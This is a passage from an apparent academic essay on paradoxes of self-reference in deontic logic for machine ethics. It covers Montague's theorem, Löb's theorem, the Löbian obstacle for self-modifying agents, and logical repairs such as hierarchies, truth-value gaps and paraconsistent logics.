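Montague's theorem applies when a designer adds the principle OA → A to a code with an obligation predicate. SDL is unaffected because it omits that principle.

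Combining A → O⌜A⌝ with principle D, which rules out conflicting duties, is also inconsistent:

1. ¬δ (if δ were true, fact to duty would give O⌜δ⌝, but δ itself implies ¬O⌜δ⌝).
2. O⌜δ⌝ (from line 1, because δ is equivalent to ¬O⌜δ⌝).
3. O⌜¬δ⌝ (from line 1, by fact to duty).
4. ¬O⌜¬δ⌝ (from line 2, by D).

This proof does not use necessitation. Without axiom D, it ends at line 3 with a conflict of duties, and axiom K would turn that conflict into a duty to do everything.

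If obligation is an operator, A → OA and D together make duty and fact coincide. This collapse is consistent, but it becomes a contradiction if obligation is a predicate, because δ, which is equivalent to ¬O⌜δ⌝, would also be equivalent to O⌜δ⌝. This is the liar paradox with "obligatory" in place of "true".

### "Obligations ought to be fulfilled"

Many codes might include the principle that obligations *ought* to be fulfilled. Adding this principle to standard deontic logic (SDL) as O(OA → A) causes no contradiction. No sensible code includes the claim that obligations are always fulfilled or that every fact is an obligation.

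With a predicate, SDL's principles become:

- K: O⌜A → B⌝ → (O⌜A⌝ → O⌜B⌝).
- D: O⌜A⌝ → ¬O⌜¬A⌝.
- Necessitation: if the code proves A, it also proves O⌜A⌝.

Adding O⌜O⌜A⌝ → A⌝ to these makes the code inconsistent:

1. (O⌜δ⌝ → δ) → δ (by the first four lines of Montague's proof, which derive δ from O⌜δ⌝ → δ).
2. O⌜O⌜δ⌝ → δ⌝ → O⌜δ⌝ (from line 1, by necessitation and K).
3. O⌜O⌜δ⌝ → δ⌝ (obligations ought to be fulfilled).
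4. O⌜δ⌝ (from lines 2 and 3).
5. ¬δ (from line 4, because δ is equivalent to ¬O⌜δ⌝).
6. O⌜¬δ⌝ (from line 5, by necessitation).

By D, lines 4 and 6 contradict each other. In 1980, Richmond Thomason published a similar result for idealised belief. The counterpart of the added axiom in his result is that the believer believes its own beliefs are true.

This result is serious for machine ethics because the principle is so modest. Deleting D does not help much, since lines 4 and 6 still give conflicting duties, and K and necessitation then make every sentence obligatory.

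Work on knowledge suggests a different way to avoid inconsistency, but it does not suit obligation. In 1960 David Kaplan and Montague showed that certain intuitive axioms for a knowledge predicate are jointly inconsistent, as *A genuinely untyped solution to the knower paradoxes* (2023) recounts. *Strengthening Consistency Results in Modal Logic* (2023) studies a version with two relevant axioms: whatever one knows is true, and one knows that whatever one knows is true. Dropping the second axiom restores consistency, provided that the logic has no rule of necessitation, which would allow the second to be derived from the first.

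The counterpart for duty would keep "duties are fulfilled" and drop "duties ought to be fulfilled". A moral code needs the opposite.

### Duties to have duties

Another plausible addition is O⌜A⌝ → O⌜O⌜A⌝⌝, which means that if something is obligatory, it ought to be obligatory. A designer might add it to express that the code's duties are themselves as they should be. With SDL's principles for a predicate, it also leads to a contradiction:

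1. O⌜δ⌝ → O⌜¬O⌜δ⌝⌝ (because δ implies ¬O⌜δ⌝, by necessitation and K).
2. O⌜δ⌝ → O⌜O⌜δ⌝⌝ (the new axiom).
3. O⌜δ⌝ → ¬O⌜¬O⌜δ⌝⌝ (from line 2, by D).
4. ¬O⌜δ⌝ (from lines 1 and 3).
5. δ (from line 4).
6. O⌜δ⌝ (from line 5, by necessitation).

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, proves the counterpart for belief and knowledge. The most widely used logic of belief contains K, D, necessitation and the axiom that whoever believes something believes that they believe it. Ahrenbach shows that this logic becomes inconsistent for "reflective" agents, those that can reason about self-referential sentences. The standard logic of knowledge implies that a reflective agent knows every sentence.

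Defenders of these logics could reply that their languages contain no self-referential sentences, and so could defenders of SDL, whose operator does not apply to names. Ahrenbach answers that people can reason about such sentences and that any advanced artificial agent will be able to do so too. He adds that logicians often use self-reference deliberately to define common knowledge, by saying that a fact is common knowledge if it is true and everybody knows that it is common knowledge.

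Dropping D works better here than it did for "obligations ought to be fulfilled". If "obligatory" means "provable in this code", then K, necessitation and the new axiom all hold, and not everything is obligatory, because a consistent code does not prove everything. But the designer would lose the principle that no action is both obligatory and forbidden.

### What remains of standard deontic logic

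If the designer adds neither of these axioms, K, D and necessitation are consistent for a predicate. One can show this by assigning duties in stages. At stage 0, nothing is obligatory. At each later stage, a sentence is obligatory if and only if it was true at the stage before.

K and D hold at every stage. If a sentence is true from some stage onwards, it is obligatory from the next stage onwards, so each use of necessitation delays the result by at most one stage. The conclusion of a proof that uses necessitation five times is therefore true from stage 5 onwards. Since no contradiction is true at any stage, the code cannot prove one.

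These stages make duties follow facts, so they are only a device for proving consistency. Once we know that the code is consistent, we can use a simpler interpretation, on which a sentence is obligatory if and only if the code proves it. On this interpretation O⌜A⌝ → O⌜O⌜A⌝⌝ is true, because whenever A is a theorem, necessitation makes O⌜A⌝ a theorem too. But the designer cannot add it as an axiom, since necessitation would then apply to everything proved using it, including δ.

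Another problem appears when duties concern infinitely many cases. Consider the principle that if each case is obligatory, so is the generalisation:

if O⌜A(n)⌝ for every number n, then O⌜A(n) for every number n⌝.

It seems reasonable that if, for each night, the robot ought to lock the door on that night, then it ought to lock the door every night. In 1985 Vann McGee proved that any theory with basic arithmetic, the corresponding principle for truth, and truth counterparts of K, D and necessitation is *ω-inconsistent*. This means that, for some formula, the theory proves each instance for 0, 1, 2 and so on, but also proves that not all of the instances hold.

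Stern's *A Note on McGee's ω-Inconsistency Result* (2018) gives a short version of the proof, which also works for obligation. Let O\*⌜A⌝ mean that A is obligatory, that it is obligatory that A is obligatory, and so on without end. Arithmetic can express this because a computer can calculate the number of each sentence in the series. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence γ such that γ ↔ ¬O\*⌜γ⌝.

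1. O⌜γ⌝ → O⌜¬O\*⌜γ⌝⌝ (because γ implies ¬O\*⌜γ⌝, by necessitation and K).
2. O⌜γ⌝ → ¬O⌜O\*⌜γ⌝⌝ (from line 1, by D).
3. O\*⌜γ⌝ → O⌜O\*⌜γ⌝⌝ (the principle about infinitely many cases, applied to the series without its first member).
4. O⌜γ⌝ → ¬O\*⌜γ⌝ (from lines 2 and 3).
5. O\*⌜γ⌝ → O⌜γ⌝ (O⌜γ⌝ is the first member of the series).
6. ¬O\*⌜γ⌝ (from lines 4 and 5).
7. γ (from line 6).

Applying necessitation repeatedly to line 7 yields O⌜γ⌝, O⌜O⌜γ⌝⌝ and every later member of the series. But according to line 6, at least one member is false.

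The code remains consistent, because the stages described above also satisfy the principle about infinitely many cases. But the code cannot be true of the ordinary counting numbers. A robot that checked the series one member at a time would find a proof of every member it checked, although its code also proves that some member of the series fails. A designer who tests codes only for contradictions would not notice this.

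The last column of the table shows the notion for which logicians published each result. Unless otherwise noted there, replacing that notion with "obligatory" in the proof gives the result for obligation.

| Principles for the predicate O | Result | Published for |
|---|---|---|
| O⌜A⌝ → A | Consistent: let nothing be obligatory | Immediate |
| A → O⌜A⌝ | Consistent: let everything be obligatory | Assertibility (Weaver, 2013) |
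| O⌜A⌝ → A, with necessitation | Inconsistent | Necessity (Montague, 1963) |
| A → O⌜A⌝, with D | Inconsistent | A variant of the liar paradox for truth |
| K, D and necessitation, with O⌜O⌜A⌝ → A⌝ | Inconsistent | Belief (compare Thomason, 1980) |
| K, D and necessitation, with O⌜A⌝ → O⌜O⌜A⌝⌝ | Inconsistent | Belief and knowledge (Ahrenbach, 2024), from Löb's theorem on provability (1955) |
| K, D and necessitation | Consistent | Truth |
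| K, D and necessitation, with the principle about infinitely many cases | Consistent but ω-inconsistent | Truth (McGee, 1985) |

Stern shows that McGee's result follows from Löb's theorem if one allows the inference from infinitely many instances to a generalisation. He also quotes Volker Halbach, Hannes Leitgeb and Philip Welch, who wrote in an earlier paper that all limiting results of this kind ultimately derive from Löb's theorem.

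### Löb's theorem and a robot that trusts its own proofs

Löb's theorem is about provability. Let Prov⌜A⌝ be the arithmetical formula that expresses "this code proves A". In 1955 the mathematician Martin Löb proved that if a code proves Prov⌜A⌝ → A, then it already proves A. The theorem holds for any code that contains enough arithmetic to establish three facts about its own proofs:

- If the code proves A, it proves Prov⌜A⌝.
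- The code proves Prov⌜A → B⌝ → (Prov⌜A⌝ → Prov⌜B⌝).
- The code proves Prov⌜A⌝ → Prov⌜Prov⌜A⌝⌝.

These have the same form as necessitation, K and the axiom about duties to have duties. The proof, as Priest sets it out in Inference, assumes that the code proves Prov⌜A⌝ → A. It then runs:

1. L ↔ (Prov⌜L⌝ → A) (the diagonal lemma supplies such a sentence L).
2. Prov⌜L → (Prov⌜L⌝ → A)⌝ (from line 1, by the first fact).
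3. Prov⌜L⌝ → Prov⌜Prov⌜L⌝ → A⌝ (from line 2, by the second fact).
4. Prov⌜L⌝ → (Prov⌜Prov⌜L⌝⌝ → Prov⌜A⌝) (from line 3, by the second fact).
5. Prov⌜L⌝ → Prov⌜Prov⌜L⌝⌝ (the third fact).
6. Prov⌜L⌝ → Prov⌜A⌝ (from lines 4 and 5).
7. Prov⌜L⌝ → A (from line 6 and the assumption).
8. L (from lines 1 and 7).
9. Prov⌜L⌝ (from line 8, by the first fact).
10. A (from lines 7 and 9).

The reasoning closely parallels Curry's paradox, which uses truth instead of provability and ends in absurdity.

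The theorem also explains why O⌜A⌝ → O⌜O⌜A⌝⌝ is inconsistent with SDL's principles. With this axiom, O satisfies all three conditions, so Löb's theorem applies to O as well as to Prov. Necessitation and D imply that 0 = 1 is not obligatory, so O⌜0 = 1⌝ → 0 = 1 is provable. It then follows by Löb's theorem that 0 = 1 is provable.

Now suppose that a designer wants the care robot to accept its own proofs as reliable, and adds this axiom for every act a:

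if my code proves that a is permitted, then a is permitted.

In symbols, this is Prov⌜Permitted(a)⌝ → Permitted(a), which is what Löb's theorem assumes. For any act a, the robot can therefore prove that a is permitted. If a is "switch off the ventilator", the ten lines above end with "switching off the ventilator is permitted". The proof uses no facts about the patient or rules about ventilators.

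A robot following the method of Bringsjord and colleagues acts only when it can prove that an action is permissible, so it would take this as enough reason to switch off the ventilator. If the code also forbids switching off the ventilator, the code is contradictory too.

The axiom that causes this looks like a safety measure. If a code is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, every instance of the axiom would be true before the designer added it. The designer can therefore believe the axiom about the robot's code, and can even prove it in a stronger system, but the robot cannot accept it about its own code without becoming unreliable.

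The problem does not depend on an obligation predicate either. "Permitted" could be an ordinary predicate of actions, or ¬O¬ with SDL's operator, since only Prov has to apply to names of sentences. The developers of the deontic cognitive event calculus were therefore right to warn that adding a provability predicate requires care.

### The Löbian obstacle

A robot that finds and checks each proof itself can act on that proof without trusting its code in general. It needs general trust when it relies on proofs it has not seen, such as those of another machine or of its own future software.

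Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, study agents that approve the construction of other agents very similar to themselves. They call these "tiling" agents because the design repeats like a pattern of tiles. Suppose the care robot acts only if it can prove that the action meets its goal. It is considering whether to activate a successor that reasons in the same system and follows the same rule. The robot knows that the successor will act only on proofs. To conclude that those actions will meet the goal, it needs the premise "if the system proves that an action meets the goal, it does".

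By Löb's theorem, the robot can prove this premise only for actions that it can already prove to meet the goal. It would therefore have to anticipate and check each of its successor's actions, which defeats the purpose of delegating. This problem is called the *Löbian obstacle*. The robot could approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system, because a strong system can often prove a weaker one sound. But that successor would need a successor with an even weaker system, and so on.

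Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, describes four situations, mostly adapted from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, in which a machine needs a proof of some sentence A before it may act:

| The machine knows | Why it cannot act |
|---|---|
| An assistant using the same system has proved A | It knows that A is provable, not that A is true |
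| It could prove A itself, but the proof is too long to write out | The same |
| For each number n, it can prove A(n) | It cannot conclude that A(n) holds for every n |
| Either A is true or A is provable | It cannot conclude that A is true |

In the first situation, the machine would have to get the assistant's proof and check it line by line, although it knows in advance that the check will succeed.

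A designer can solve the first two problems by letting the machine act on a proof that A is provable as well as on a proof of A, but the other two problems remain. The designer also cannot tell the machine to ignore the words "it is provable that" wherever they occur. Standard arithmetic proves that if it can prove its own consistency, it is inconsistent. Removing the reference to provability would turn this into "if arithmetic is consistent, it is inconsistent", which is false if arithmetic is consistent.

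The third problem resembles McGee's result, and no consistent system that contains enough arithmetic can avoid it. Let A(n) be "n is not the number of a proof of 0 = 1 in this system". The system can prove that each A(n) is provable. If n is not the number of such a proof, a finite calculation proves A(n). If it is, the system is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n). If the system could infer "A(n) holds for every n" from the fact that each A(n) is provable, it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

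Weaver responds with a predicate □ for "assertible". A sentence is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification, not merely a formal proof in a particular system. His axioms include A → □⌜A⌝, on the grounds that whatever has a justification can be recognised as having one. He omits □⌜A⌝ → A because it would endorse all justifications at once, including any that depend on this principle. He also uses intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that a sentence about assertibility is either true or false.

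These restrictions keep self-reference from causing a contradiction. Let M be a sentence equivalent to ¬□⌜M⌝. If M is true, it is assertible, but M implies that it is not. So ¬M is provable, and □⌜¬M⌝ follows. In classical logic, ¬M would also give □⌜M⌝, so both M and ¬M would be assertible. Intuitionistic logic does not allow the step from ¬M to □⌜M⌝.

A system with Weaver's predicate can prove that all its own theorems are assertible and that its consistency is assertible. Weaver adds a rule that if proving A permits the machine to take an action, proving □⌜A⌝ permits the same action. This rule resolves all four situations. He also proves that if the arithmetic the system starts from is true, the system never proves a false arithmetical sentence or proves that such a sentence is assertible.

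This result makes it safer for a robot to act on what is assertible, but the assurance covers only arithmetic. The designer must still judge whether the rules about sedatives and ventilators are correct. The designer must also accept the new rule for action from outside the system, because the robot cannot infer A from □⌜A⌝. One also cannot read □ as "obligatory", because A → □⌜A⌝ would then make every fact a duty.

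Weaver acknowledges that delegating actions is harder than delegating proofs. One solution is to let the second machine prove theorems but not act, so that the first machine remains in control. If the second machine has to act, he proposes a different degree of assertibility for each machine. The first machine must prove that its action makes it assertible κ₁ times over that the goal will be achieved, the second κ₂ times over, and so on, where each κ is one greater than the next.

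Each machine can approve its successor because the successor's condition is one degree stricter. With ordinary numbers the series would eventually reach zero, but Weaver gives the numbers no definite values, so the series never ends. He suggests thinking of κ₁ as an unspecified, very large number and admits that the solution is nonstandard. Weaver says that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper also contains two constructions in which each agent can justify activating the next without the agents' ability to prove things falling below a fixed level. He calls these clever but also nonstandard.

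Other responses change how the agent reasons. Ahrenbach removes some of the problematic axioms and proposes two logics of knowledge and belief in which Löb's theorem causes no inconsistency. He is reluctant to give up the axiom that whatever is known is true, because doing so would go against the whole history of Western philosophy.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers a method that estimates quantities from incomplete arguments instead of proving theorems. Such a method would trust itself if it changed its estimate on learning that a convincing argument exists, before seeing the argument. The paper considers this plausible, since Löb's theorem does not seem to apply, but notes that nobody can investigate the idea properly without a clearer picture of how the method would work. It also mentions that proof systems have a limited form of self-trust. ZFC, the standard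 theory of sets, can prove the consistency of any given finite set of its own axioms, though this does not amount to a proof that all of them are consistent together.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) returns to tiling with agents that choose the action with the highest expected utility, the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the obstacle does not affect agents who reason with probabilities, but he did not show that such agents would preserve their design. The paper sketches basic results of this kind for several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a policy in advance and does not revise it as information arrives.

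If a robot that may act only on a proof of permissibility switched to probabilities, it could still place a high degree of trust in its successor, but it would no longer have a proof that the successor's actions are permitted. The code was written in formal logic to provide such proofs.

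## Repairs for self-reference and what they cost

Two sentences make good tests for a repair. One is δ, which is equivalent to "δ is not obligatory". A repair should stop δ from ruining the code. The other is ρ, the care robot's rule "obey every rule of this code", which a designer may well want. A repair should let the code contain ρ and let the robot record that it has broken ρ.

Suppose the code has three rules: lock the door, give the medicine, and ρ. The robot then fulfils ρ if and only if it locks the door, gives the medicine and fulfils ρ. If it leaves the door unlocked, it breaks ρ. If it does both jobs, the condition reduces to "it fulfils ρ if and only if it fulfils ρ", which is circular but harmless. Fulfilling a rule means making a sentence true, so a formal version of ρ needs a truth predicate, written T⌜A⌝. In classical logic an unrestricted truth predicate leads to the liar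 paradox, so a repair has to deal with truth as well as duty.

### Ranked levels

One repair gives each obligation predicate a rank. O₁ holds only of sentences without any obligation predicate, O₂ only of sentences that contain no obligation predicate except O₁, and so on. Grim notes in *Operators in the Paradox of the Knower* that Brian Skyrms, Tyler Burge and C. Anthony Anderson all used hierarchies to protect predicates for necessity or knowledge.

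The diagonal lemma still produces a sentence δ₁ equivalent to ¬O₁⌜δ₁⌝. But δ₁ contains O₁, so O₁ does not hold of it, which makes δ₁ true. Necessitation at the next rank gives O₂⌜δ₁⌝, which is compatible with ¬O₁⌜δ₁⌝. The hierarchy is consistent because each predicate concerns only sentences that already have a truth value at a lower rank.

As in Russell's theory of types, a rule can cover only rules of lower rank, so ρ no longer covers itself. This matters little, since applying ρ to itself requires nothing new. Excluding rules that refer to each other is a bigger loss. Suppose the day nurse writes "follow every rule the night nurse has written", and the night nurse writes "follow every rule the day nurse has written". A robot that obeys all their other rules can obey these two as well. But each rule would need a higher rank than the other, so a ranked code cannot contain both.

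One natural ranking is by time. In *Languages with Self-Reference II*, Perlis (1988) imagines an agent with exactly two beliefs that then forms another, "I have only two beliefs". Forming this belief makes it false. He thinks an agent can at best describe itself as it was a moment earlier, and he mentions but does not develop a hierarchy of theories, each about the one before. With such a hierarchy, the care robot could check in the evening whether it had obeyed the rules in force that morning.

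### Obligation as an operator

Standard deontic logic (SDL) avoids δ because its operator O does not apply to names of sentences. To express ρ, logicians can add variables for propositions. The formula "for every p, if Op then p" means that no obligation goes unfulfilled, and putting O in front makes this a duty. The addition is consistent, since the formula is true in any situation that is acceptable by its own standards.

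However, a robot reads its rules from a file. To report that it broke the third rule, or to compare a new rule with the old ones, it must connect propositions with texts. Grim and Perlis each show that such a connection can bring the paradoxes back.

Grim uses sentences as code names for other formulas, much as Gödel used numbers. He then adds an operator that attaches to a code sentence and means "the formula that this sentence encodes is known". The diagonal lemma holds for this operator, so axioms like those in Montague's theorem produce a contradiction. In the same system, an operator that attaches directly to a formula can satisfy the corresponding axioms consistently. Grim concludes that the risk of contradiction depends on how much a language can express, not on the grammatical difference between operators and predicates.

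Perlis argues that an intelligent agent needs to talk about changing the words in a sentence, as in "if you had said 'John' instead of 'Mr. Smith', I would have understood". He considers an operator Sub(P, Q, R), which asserts the result of replacing every occurrence of R in P, except the last, with Q. A contradiction follows quickly:

1. Let N be the sentence ¬Sub(P, P, P), for any sentence P.
2. Sub(N, N, P) asserts the result of replacing the first two occurrences of P in N with N.
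3. That result is ¬Sub(N, N, P).
4. Sub(N, N, P) is therefore equivalent to its own negation.

This proof works because Sub asserts the sentence it builds, and so acts as an unrestricted truth operator. It does not involve duty or knowledge.

Perlis therefore tries a weaker truth predicate, which is consistent in ordinary first-order logic. With this predicate, T⌜A⌝ is equivalent to A with each ¬T⌜B⌝ replaced by T⌜¬B⌝. Let σ be a sentence equivalent to ¬O T⌜σ⌝, where O is an operator. σ has no negation sign directly before T, so T⌜σ⌝ ↔ σ. By necessitation and axiom K, O T⌜σ⌝ ↔ Oσ, and so σ ↔ ¬Oσ.

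The operator now has its own version of δ. Perlis uses this construction to refute logics of knowledge in which whatever one knows is true. The construction also affects SDL, because the earlier proof about "obligations ought to be fulfilled" works for σ too. An operator is therefore safe only for a robot that cannot both name its sentences and assert them by name.

### Sentences without a truth value

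Saul Kripke's 1975 theory of truth leaves paradoxical sentences without a truth value. *Logical Theories for Agent Introspection* (Bolander, 2003) uses a similar construction in its consistency proofs. Applying it to duty involves two situations. In the actual one, the robot has left the door unlocked, and in the ideal one, it has locked the door and given the medicine. In both situations, O⌜A⌝ has whatever value A has in the ideal one.

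At first, only sentences about doors, medicines and other ordinary facts have truth values. More sentences receive values in rounds. For example, "A and B" becomes false as soon as one part is false, and true once both parts are true. No round changes a value assigned earlier, and the process ends when a round assigns no new values.

"The door ought to be locked" soon becomes true in both situations. The sentence δ never receives a value, because its value depends on O⌜δ⌝, which depends on δ.

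The rule ρ is false in the actual situation because the door is unlocked. In the ideal situation, the robot has obeyed the other two rules, so the value of ρ depends only on T⌜ρ⌝, which in turn depends on ρ. Neither ρ nor O⌜ρ⌝ therefore has a value there. Oddly, the robot can record that it broke ρ but cannot establish that it ought to obey ρ. A designer can correct this by making ρ true in the ideal situation from the start, since later rounds preserve that value.

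This repair weakens logic, because "O⌜δ⌝ or not O⌜δ⌝" has no truth value, and neither do the instances of K and D that concern δ alone. Perlis's truth predicate, which adapts Kripke's idea, keeps classical logic, but if λ is equivalent to ¬T⌜λ⌝, the predicate makes T⌜λ⌝ equivalent to T⌜¬λ⌝. On the natural reading, neither λ nor its negation is true. The robot must then accept λ while also accepting that λ is not true.

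A further objection concerns the phrase "has no value". Suppose the robot can use this phrase in its own language, perhaps to warn its overseers about a rule. The diagonal lemma then supplies a sentence δ′ equivalent to "O⌜δ′⌝ is false or has no value". In the ideal situation, O⌜δ′⌝ has the same value as δ′, which leaves three cases:

- If δ′ is true, so is O⌜δ′⌝, and δ′ is therefore false.
- If δ′ is false, so is O⌜δ′⌝, and δ′ is therefore true.
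- If δ′ has no value, neither does O⌜δ′⌝, and δ′ is therefore true.

Every case is contradictory, so the code cannot contain a phrase that the designer needs to explain the code. The designer can put such warnings in a separate language for talking about the code, but that language is one level above the code, which reintroduces the hierarchy.

### Principles that cover only some sentences

Paradoxical sentences do no harm if the principles about duty do not apply to them. Bolander takes this approach to knowledge and belief. He sees no good reason to let an agent reason about pathologically self-referential sentences, so he looks for the largest class of sentences to which the usual principles can safely apply.

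Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque had already shown that a class of "regular" sentences is safe. For duty, a regular sentence may apply O to the name of a particular regular sentence but never to a variable. "It ought to be that the door is locked" is regular, while "every rule the nurse approved is obligatory" is not. Bolander objects that an operator could express everything regular sentences can, so restricting the predicate to them removes the reason for using one.

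His own example shows why a wider class needs care. A robot that moves blocks has no information about a striped block, so it stores the sentence "I know nothing about the striped block" as something it knows. But this sentence is itself about the striped block. If everything the robot knows is true, the robot both knows the sentence and does not know it.

Bolander first limits the claim to sentences that do not mention knowledge. This is not quite enough, because the robot also knows by logic alone that the striped block is on the floor or is not on the floor. He therefore limits the claim further, to simple statements and their negations. The claim then means, as intended, that the robot knows no basic fact about the striped block.

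More generally, a sentence is *protected* if, wherever it applies the predicate to a variable, a condition restricts that variable to regular sentences. Bolander proves that seven principles are jointly consistent when restricted to protected sentences. Read as principles about duty, they include K, D, "obligations ought to be fulfilled" and "duties ought to be duties" (O⌜A⌝ → O⌜O⌜A⌝⌝). Without the restriction, the last two each led to a contradiction. His version of necessitation is also weaker than the usual rule, since it covers only what arithmetic proves, not everything the code proves.

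In Bolander's models, the predicate holds of exactly the true protected sentences, so his proof alone does not show that the robot can break a duty. We can show this by taking a model in which the door is locked and unlocking the door without changing the list of obligatory sentences. The four principles just named concern only what is on the list, so they remain true. "The door ought to be locked" also remains true, but the door is now unlocked, so the robot has broken that duty.

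The sentence δ is not protected, so the principles do not apply to it. The original ρ is not protected either, because the rules it covers include ρ itself, which is not regular. The repair used for the striped block also works here. "Obey every *regular* rule of this code" is protected, and it requires everything that ρ required of the robot in handling doors and medicines.

The restricted version of ρ also excludes other general rules that are not regular, such as "Obey every rule the nurse approved." Bolander acknowledges that his definition seems to introduce two levels of sentences. The designer has to weaken statements such as "no two duties conflict" to "no two regular duties conflict" before the robot can apply the principles to them.

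### A separate truth predicate

Gorbow (2025), in *A Genuinely Untyped Explanation of Common Belief and Knowledge*, keeps principles that cover every sentence but changes how one of them is expressed. The axiom K⌜A⌝ → A, where K stands for "known", uses the sentence A itself. Gorbow replaces it with "for every x, if x is known, then x is true", which uses a separate truth predicate. He proves that the resulting theory of knowledge is consistent.

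The truth predicate comes from a system by Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard. Its rules allow inferring T⌜A⌝ from a proof of A, and A from a proof of T⌜A⌝. But the system does not include the conditional T⌜A⌝ → A for every sentence A, so the step from "whatever is known is true" to K⌜δ⌝ → δ fails.

For a moral code, the corresponding axiom is that it ought to be that every obligatory sentence is true. A version of the method Gorbow uses shows that this axiom is compatible with K, D, necessitation and a broken duty. The proof again uses the actual and ideal situations, and it assigns truth and duty in stages, starting from nothing as in the earlier consistency proof. At each later stage, a sentence counts as true in a situation if it held there one stage earlier, and as obligatory if it held in the ideal situation one stage earlier.

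In the ideal situation, "true" and "obligatory" therefore apply to the same sentences at every stage. "Every obligatory sentence is true" always holds there, so it is obligatory in both situations from stage 1 on. In the actual situation, the door ought to be locked but is not. The sentence δ switches between holding and not holding in the ideal situation, so the code never proves it.

The rule ρ again depends on the starting point. If nothing counts as true at stage 0, ρ fails in the ideal situation at every stage, because it requires its own truth. If the designer starts with ρ on the lists of true and obligatory sentences, it holds there at every stage.

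This approach has two drawbacks. The robot cannot always infer T⌜A⌝ from A, or A from T⌜A⌝, when it reasons from assumptions, although it can do so for ordinary facts. The theory is also ω-inconsistent, because Friedman and Sheard's truth predicate satisfies the conditions of McGee's theorem.

Perlis had separated truth from belief in a similar way, by defining knowledge as true belief and belief as provability. He calls the result "static". If "obligatory" means "provable from these rules", the designer has to write a new definition whenever the nurse adds a rule.

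### Letting the contradiction stand

A code can also keep the contradiction and stop it from spreading. Coniglio and Peron (2009), in *A Paraconsistentist Approach to Chisholm's Paradox*, do this using logics with a connective ◦, where ◦A marks A as consistent. In mbC, the simplest of these logics, A and ¬A do not imply everything, but A, ¬A and ◦A together do. A designer could mark "the ventilator is on" as consistent and leave δ unmarked.

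Coniglio and Peron define a deontic counterpart, in which OA and O¬A make everything obligatory only if a similar mark is present. They observe that a logic with the usual K and necessitation can tolerate conflicting duties only if it also tolerates ordinary contradictions. Otherwise, conflicting duties make everything obligatory, as they do in SDL. They trace Chisholm's puzzle partly to classical logic, which treats so many formulas as equivalent that the puzzle's four statements depend on one another.

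Montague's argument still works in mbC because "A or ¬A" remains an axiom, so a code with his principles proves both O⌜δ⌝ and ¬O⌜δ⌝. As intended, this contradiction by itself implies nothing about the ventilator.

But the connective ◦ also lets us define a stronger negation. The formula "◦A and A and ¬A", abbreviated ⊥, implies everything, and Coniglio and Peron point out that A → ⊥ behaves exactly like the classical negation of A. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence equivalent to "if this sentence is obligatory, then ⊥", and ◦ does not confine the result.

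### Curry's paradox

That sentence is an instance of Curry's paradox, which needs no negation. Consider the rule "if this rule is binding, then A", where A could be "the house burns down". Taking "binding" to mean "obligatory", the diagonal lemma provides a sentence κ equivalent to O⌜κ⌝ → A. With Montague's principles, the proof is:

1. O⌜κ⌝ → κ (whatever is obligatory is the case).
2. O⌜κ⌝ → (O⌜κ⌝ → A) (from line 1, because κ implies O⌜κ⌝ → A).
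3. O⌜κ⌝ → A (from line 2, by contraction).
4. κ (from line 3, because O⌜κ⌝ → A implies κ).
5. O⌜κ⌝ (from line 4, by necessitation).
6. A (from lines 3 and 5).

Contraction is the step from "if B, then if B then C" to "if B then C". It lets someone use an assumption twice in a proof and count it once. Whether the logic accepts explosion makes no difference, since no line of the proof contains a negation.

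A sensible code omits the principle in line 1, but "obligations ought to be fulfilled" causes nearly as much damage:

1. (O⌜κ⌝ → κ) → (O⌜κ⌝ → (O⌜κ⌝ → A)) (because κ implies O⌜κ⌝ → A).
2. (O⌜κ⌝ → κ) → κ (from line 1, by contraction and the equivalence for κ).
3. O⌜O⌜κ⌝ → κ⌝ → O⌜κ⌝ (from line 2, by necessitation and K).
4. O⌜κ⌝ (from line 3, because obligations ought to be fulfilled).
5. O⌜O⌜κ⌝ → A⌝ (from line 4, by necessitation and K, because κ implies O⌜κ⌝ → A).
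6. O⌜O⌜κ⌝⌝ (from line 4, by necessitation).
7. O⌜A⌝ (from lines 5 and 6, by K).

It ought to be that the house burns down, and the same argument works for any other A. The argument does not use principle D, so giving up D does not help.

These proofs rule out mbC as a repair, because its axioms include all of negation-free classical logic, and therefore contraction. They also rule out the relevance logic R. In R, the contradiction about δ does not imply everything, but R accepts contraction, so κ still makes everything in the code provable. KR is worse because it has both contraction and explosion, so either δ or κ alone gives that result. Restall (2008) argues in *Curry's Revenge* that Curry's paradox is very hard to avoid for anyone who changes the logic and still wants a coherent account of meaning.

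### One logic for both problems

A designer who wants both one-way and self-referential principles needs a logic that avoids Mally's collapse and Curry's paradox. Lokhorst tested seven logics for the collapse but not for Curry's paradox, so the comparison below goes beyond his results.

| Logic | Mally's axioms yield | Contraction | Explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| S°T (strict implication) | A → OA and OA → A | – | – |
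| Ł (Łukasiewicz) | A → OA and OA → A | no | yes |
| H (Heyting) | A → OA | yes | yes |
| R | neither | yes | no |
| RM | neither | yes | no |
| RM3 | OA → A | yes | no |
| KR | neither | yes | yes |

S°T fails the test for the collapse, so it is ruled out whatever its other properties. None of the other six passes both tests. Of those six, only Ł lacks contraction. Sentences in Ł have degrees of truth from 0 to 1. A conditional has degree 1 if its second half is at least as true as its first. Otherwise, its degree is 1 minus the difference between the two. If A has degree ½ and B has degree 0, then A → B has degree ½, and A → (A → B) has degree 1. Contraction would infer A → B from A → (A → B), going from a sentence of degree 1 to one of degree ½.

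Ł collapses because it has the axiom A → (B → A), which allows a proof to leave an assumption unused. The logic mbC has the same axiom, so with Mally's axioms it too would prove A → OA. Curry's paradox comes from using an assumption more than once. R rules out unused assumptions but allows reuse, while RW, which is R without contraction, rules out both.

Everything RW proves with Mally's axioms is also provable in R with those axioms. Since R with those axioms does not collapse or prove principle D, neither does RW. A designer can add D, since even R with Mally's axioms and D does not collapse.

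RW also blocks both of the Curry proofs above, but Mally's first axiom reopens the gap. With O⌜B⌝ → O⌜B⌝ in place of A, that axiom gives the formula (O⌜B⌝ and (B → C)) → O⌜C⌝ in RW. A new proof then runs:

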